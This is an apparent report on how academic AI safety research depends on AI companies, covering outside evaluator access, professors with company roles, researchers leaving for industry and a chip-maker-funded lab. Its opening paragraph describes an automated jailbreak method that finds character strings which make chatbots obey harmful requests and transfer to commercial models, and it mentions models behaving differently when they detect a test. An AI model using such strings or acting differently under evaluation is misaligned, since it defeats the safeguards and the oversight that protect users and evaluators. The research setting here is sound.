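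University researchers can sometimes manage without full access to companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, used an automated search to find strings of characters that would make a chatbot obey harmful requests (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). They ran the search on open models, whose weights they could see, then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. The strings often worked there too. An open model from SOFAIR could be useful in the same way if it is good enough. But researchers who want to know whether one company's model behaves differently when it detects a test will eventually need access to that model.

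In late 2026 both companies gave access to some outside groups, but not to universities. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

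The companies had practical reasons to prefer these organisations. METR's staff do this work full time and can start within weeks, whereas professors also have to teach and doctoral students need to publish theses that anyone can read. A university could still send someone on leave to METR, or write a contract that lets a student publish after a fixed delay, as contracts between medical researchers and drug companies often do. Until universities make such arrangements, most of the people who know the newest models best will work at organisations that can't train their successors.

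The range of research topics may also narrow. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared those from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with those from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. Much of the evidence about these problems is in the companies' own records of how people use their products, so academics can't easily fill the gap. The companies may have practical reasons for this focus, though. Alignment is difficult, and it makes sense for them to work on problems that have to be solved while building models.

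Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have their own institutes too, which gives researchers who want to study AI's wider effects another option outside universities. These institutes can use company data that professors won't see, but the companies they study set their budgets.

### Professors with company roles

Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, chairs the safety and security committee on OpenAI's board, and co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. OpenAI has given the committee the power to delay a model's release, so he has more influence over an AI company's decisions than almost any other academic.

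A department head also has some influence over who gets hired and promoted. If an assistant professor in Kolter's department discovered that an OpenAI model was more dangerous than the company had said, publishing the finding would embarrass a company whose safety Kolter helps oversee. Kolter might well welcome the finding, since his committee needs that information, and there is no sign that he has ever discouraged such work. But the assistant professor couldn't be sure of his reaction in advance, and might choose another topic without telling anyone why.

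Universities usually deal with such conflicts by requiring people to disclose their interests and stay out of certain decisions. This works for Kolter, whose roles are public, but less well when people don't disclose their ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked research on social media in leading journals against public records of its authors' past funding, employment and collaborations. Half of the research had industry ties that could have been disclosed, and most of those ties did not appear in the published papers. Research with such ties was also less likely to examine the effects of features that platforms apply to all their users. This is a correlation, and it may arise because researchers interested in individual users find it easier to work with companies. The findings also come from another field, but social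 media researchers depended on companies for data much as AI safety researchers depend on them for models.

The counterargument is that a committee whose members had no company ties would know much less about how AI companies work. Kolter is qualified for the OpenAI job largely because of his research on attacks, and what he learns in that job may help him judge better which problems his students should study.

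UKRI's call encouraged even closer ties, suggesting that companies could top up academics' salaries, host them in company buildings or endow chairs. An endowed chair would do more for AI safety as a discipline than computing would, because it lasts even if the donor loses interest. Google DeepMind has paid for chairs before, including the DeepMind Professorship of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford, held by Michael Bronstein, one of SOFAIR's academic partners. But as with Russell's chair at Berkeley, the university doesn't have to give it to a safety researcher.

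### Researchers who leave

Companies also draw researchers out of universities. Ahmed and colleagues found that 21% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The number of AI professors companies hired away from universities grew eightfold after 2006. These figures cover AI as a whole and end before ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about safety researchers today. However, nearly half of CHAI's former doctoral students also work for companies.

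When a professor leaves, students lose a teacher as well as a supervisor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin studied departures between 2004 and 2018 and found that students at the affected universities later created fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Start-ups are a poor measure of research, but the finding suggests that universities don't replace these professors quickly.

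A safety researcher may still do more good at a company than at a university. Leike and Christiano's work on training models from human feedback changed how companies build chatbots, and neither needed a professorship to do it. Some students also choose a doctorate in AI because it leads to company jobs, so universities would have fewer doctoral students without those jobs. Losing researchers to companies is worst for a field that is trying to become a discipline, because it has few professors to begin with. Computer science departments also had trouble filling posts in the 1970s, but their universities had already created those posts.

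BOLD offers senior researchers fellowships with freedom and a lot of computing power, and plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts the lab's share of the public money at £30 million, or about £5 million a year on average. With Nvidia's donated chips as well, BOLD might keep some researchers who would otherwise leave academia because experiments there are too small, but it won't do much to keep those who leave for the salary.

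### The case for company ties

Without help from companies, academic safety research would risk being limited to old or small models. A method for supervising agents may work on a model that fits on one university machine but fail on one a thousand times larger, and the only way to find out is to test it on the larger model. Governments can pay for some of the necessary computing, but they can't supply experience of running agents for millions of customers. Academics who refuse company help aren't necessarily independent either. They may instead depend on one foundation, as many safety researchers do, and that foundation has its own views about which risks matter.

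Nvidia is also a better donor than most AI companies would be. It supplies nearly all of them, so a paper that exposes a flaw in one company's chatbot does it little harm. But a finding that agents in general are too dangerous to sell would reduce demand for its chips, and a programme on agent safety has to be free to reach that conclusion. An independent panel could provide some of that freedom by allocating the computing for all five years at the start, and Nvidia could agree in writing not to see papers before publication.

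Computer science offers an encouraging precedent. IBM surely had commercial reasons for giving computers to American universities in the 1950s, but the machines helped to start a discipline that IBM did not control. Because the gifts came with a duty to teach programming, people had to plan and teach courses, and some of them later asked for departments. Nvidia has asked only for research. If it required each university that takes its computing to teach a course in AI safety, the university would need a lecturer, and the gift would cost Nvidia no more.
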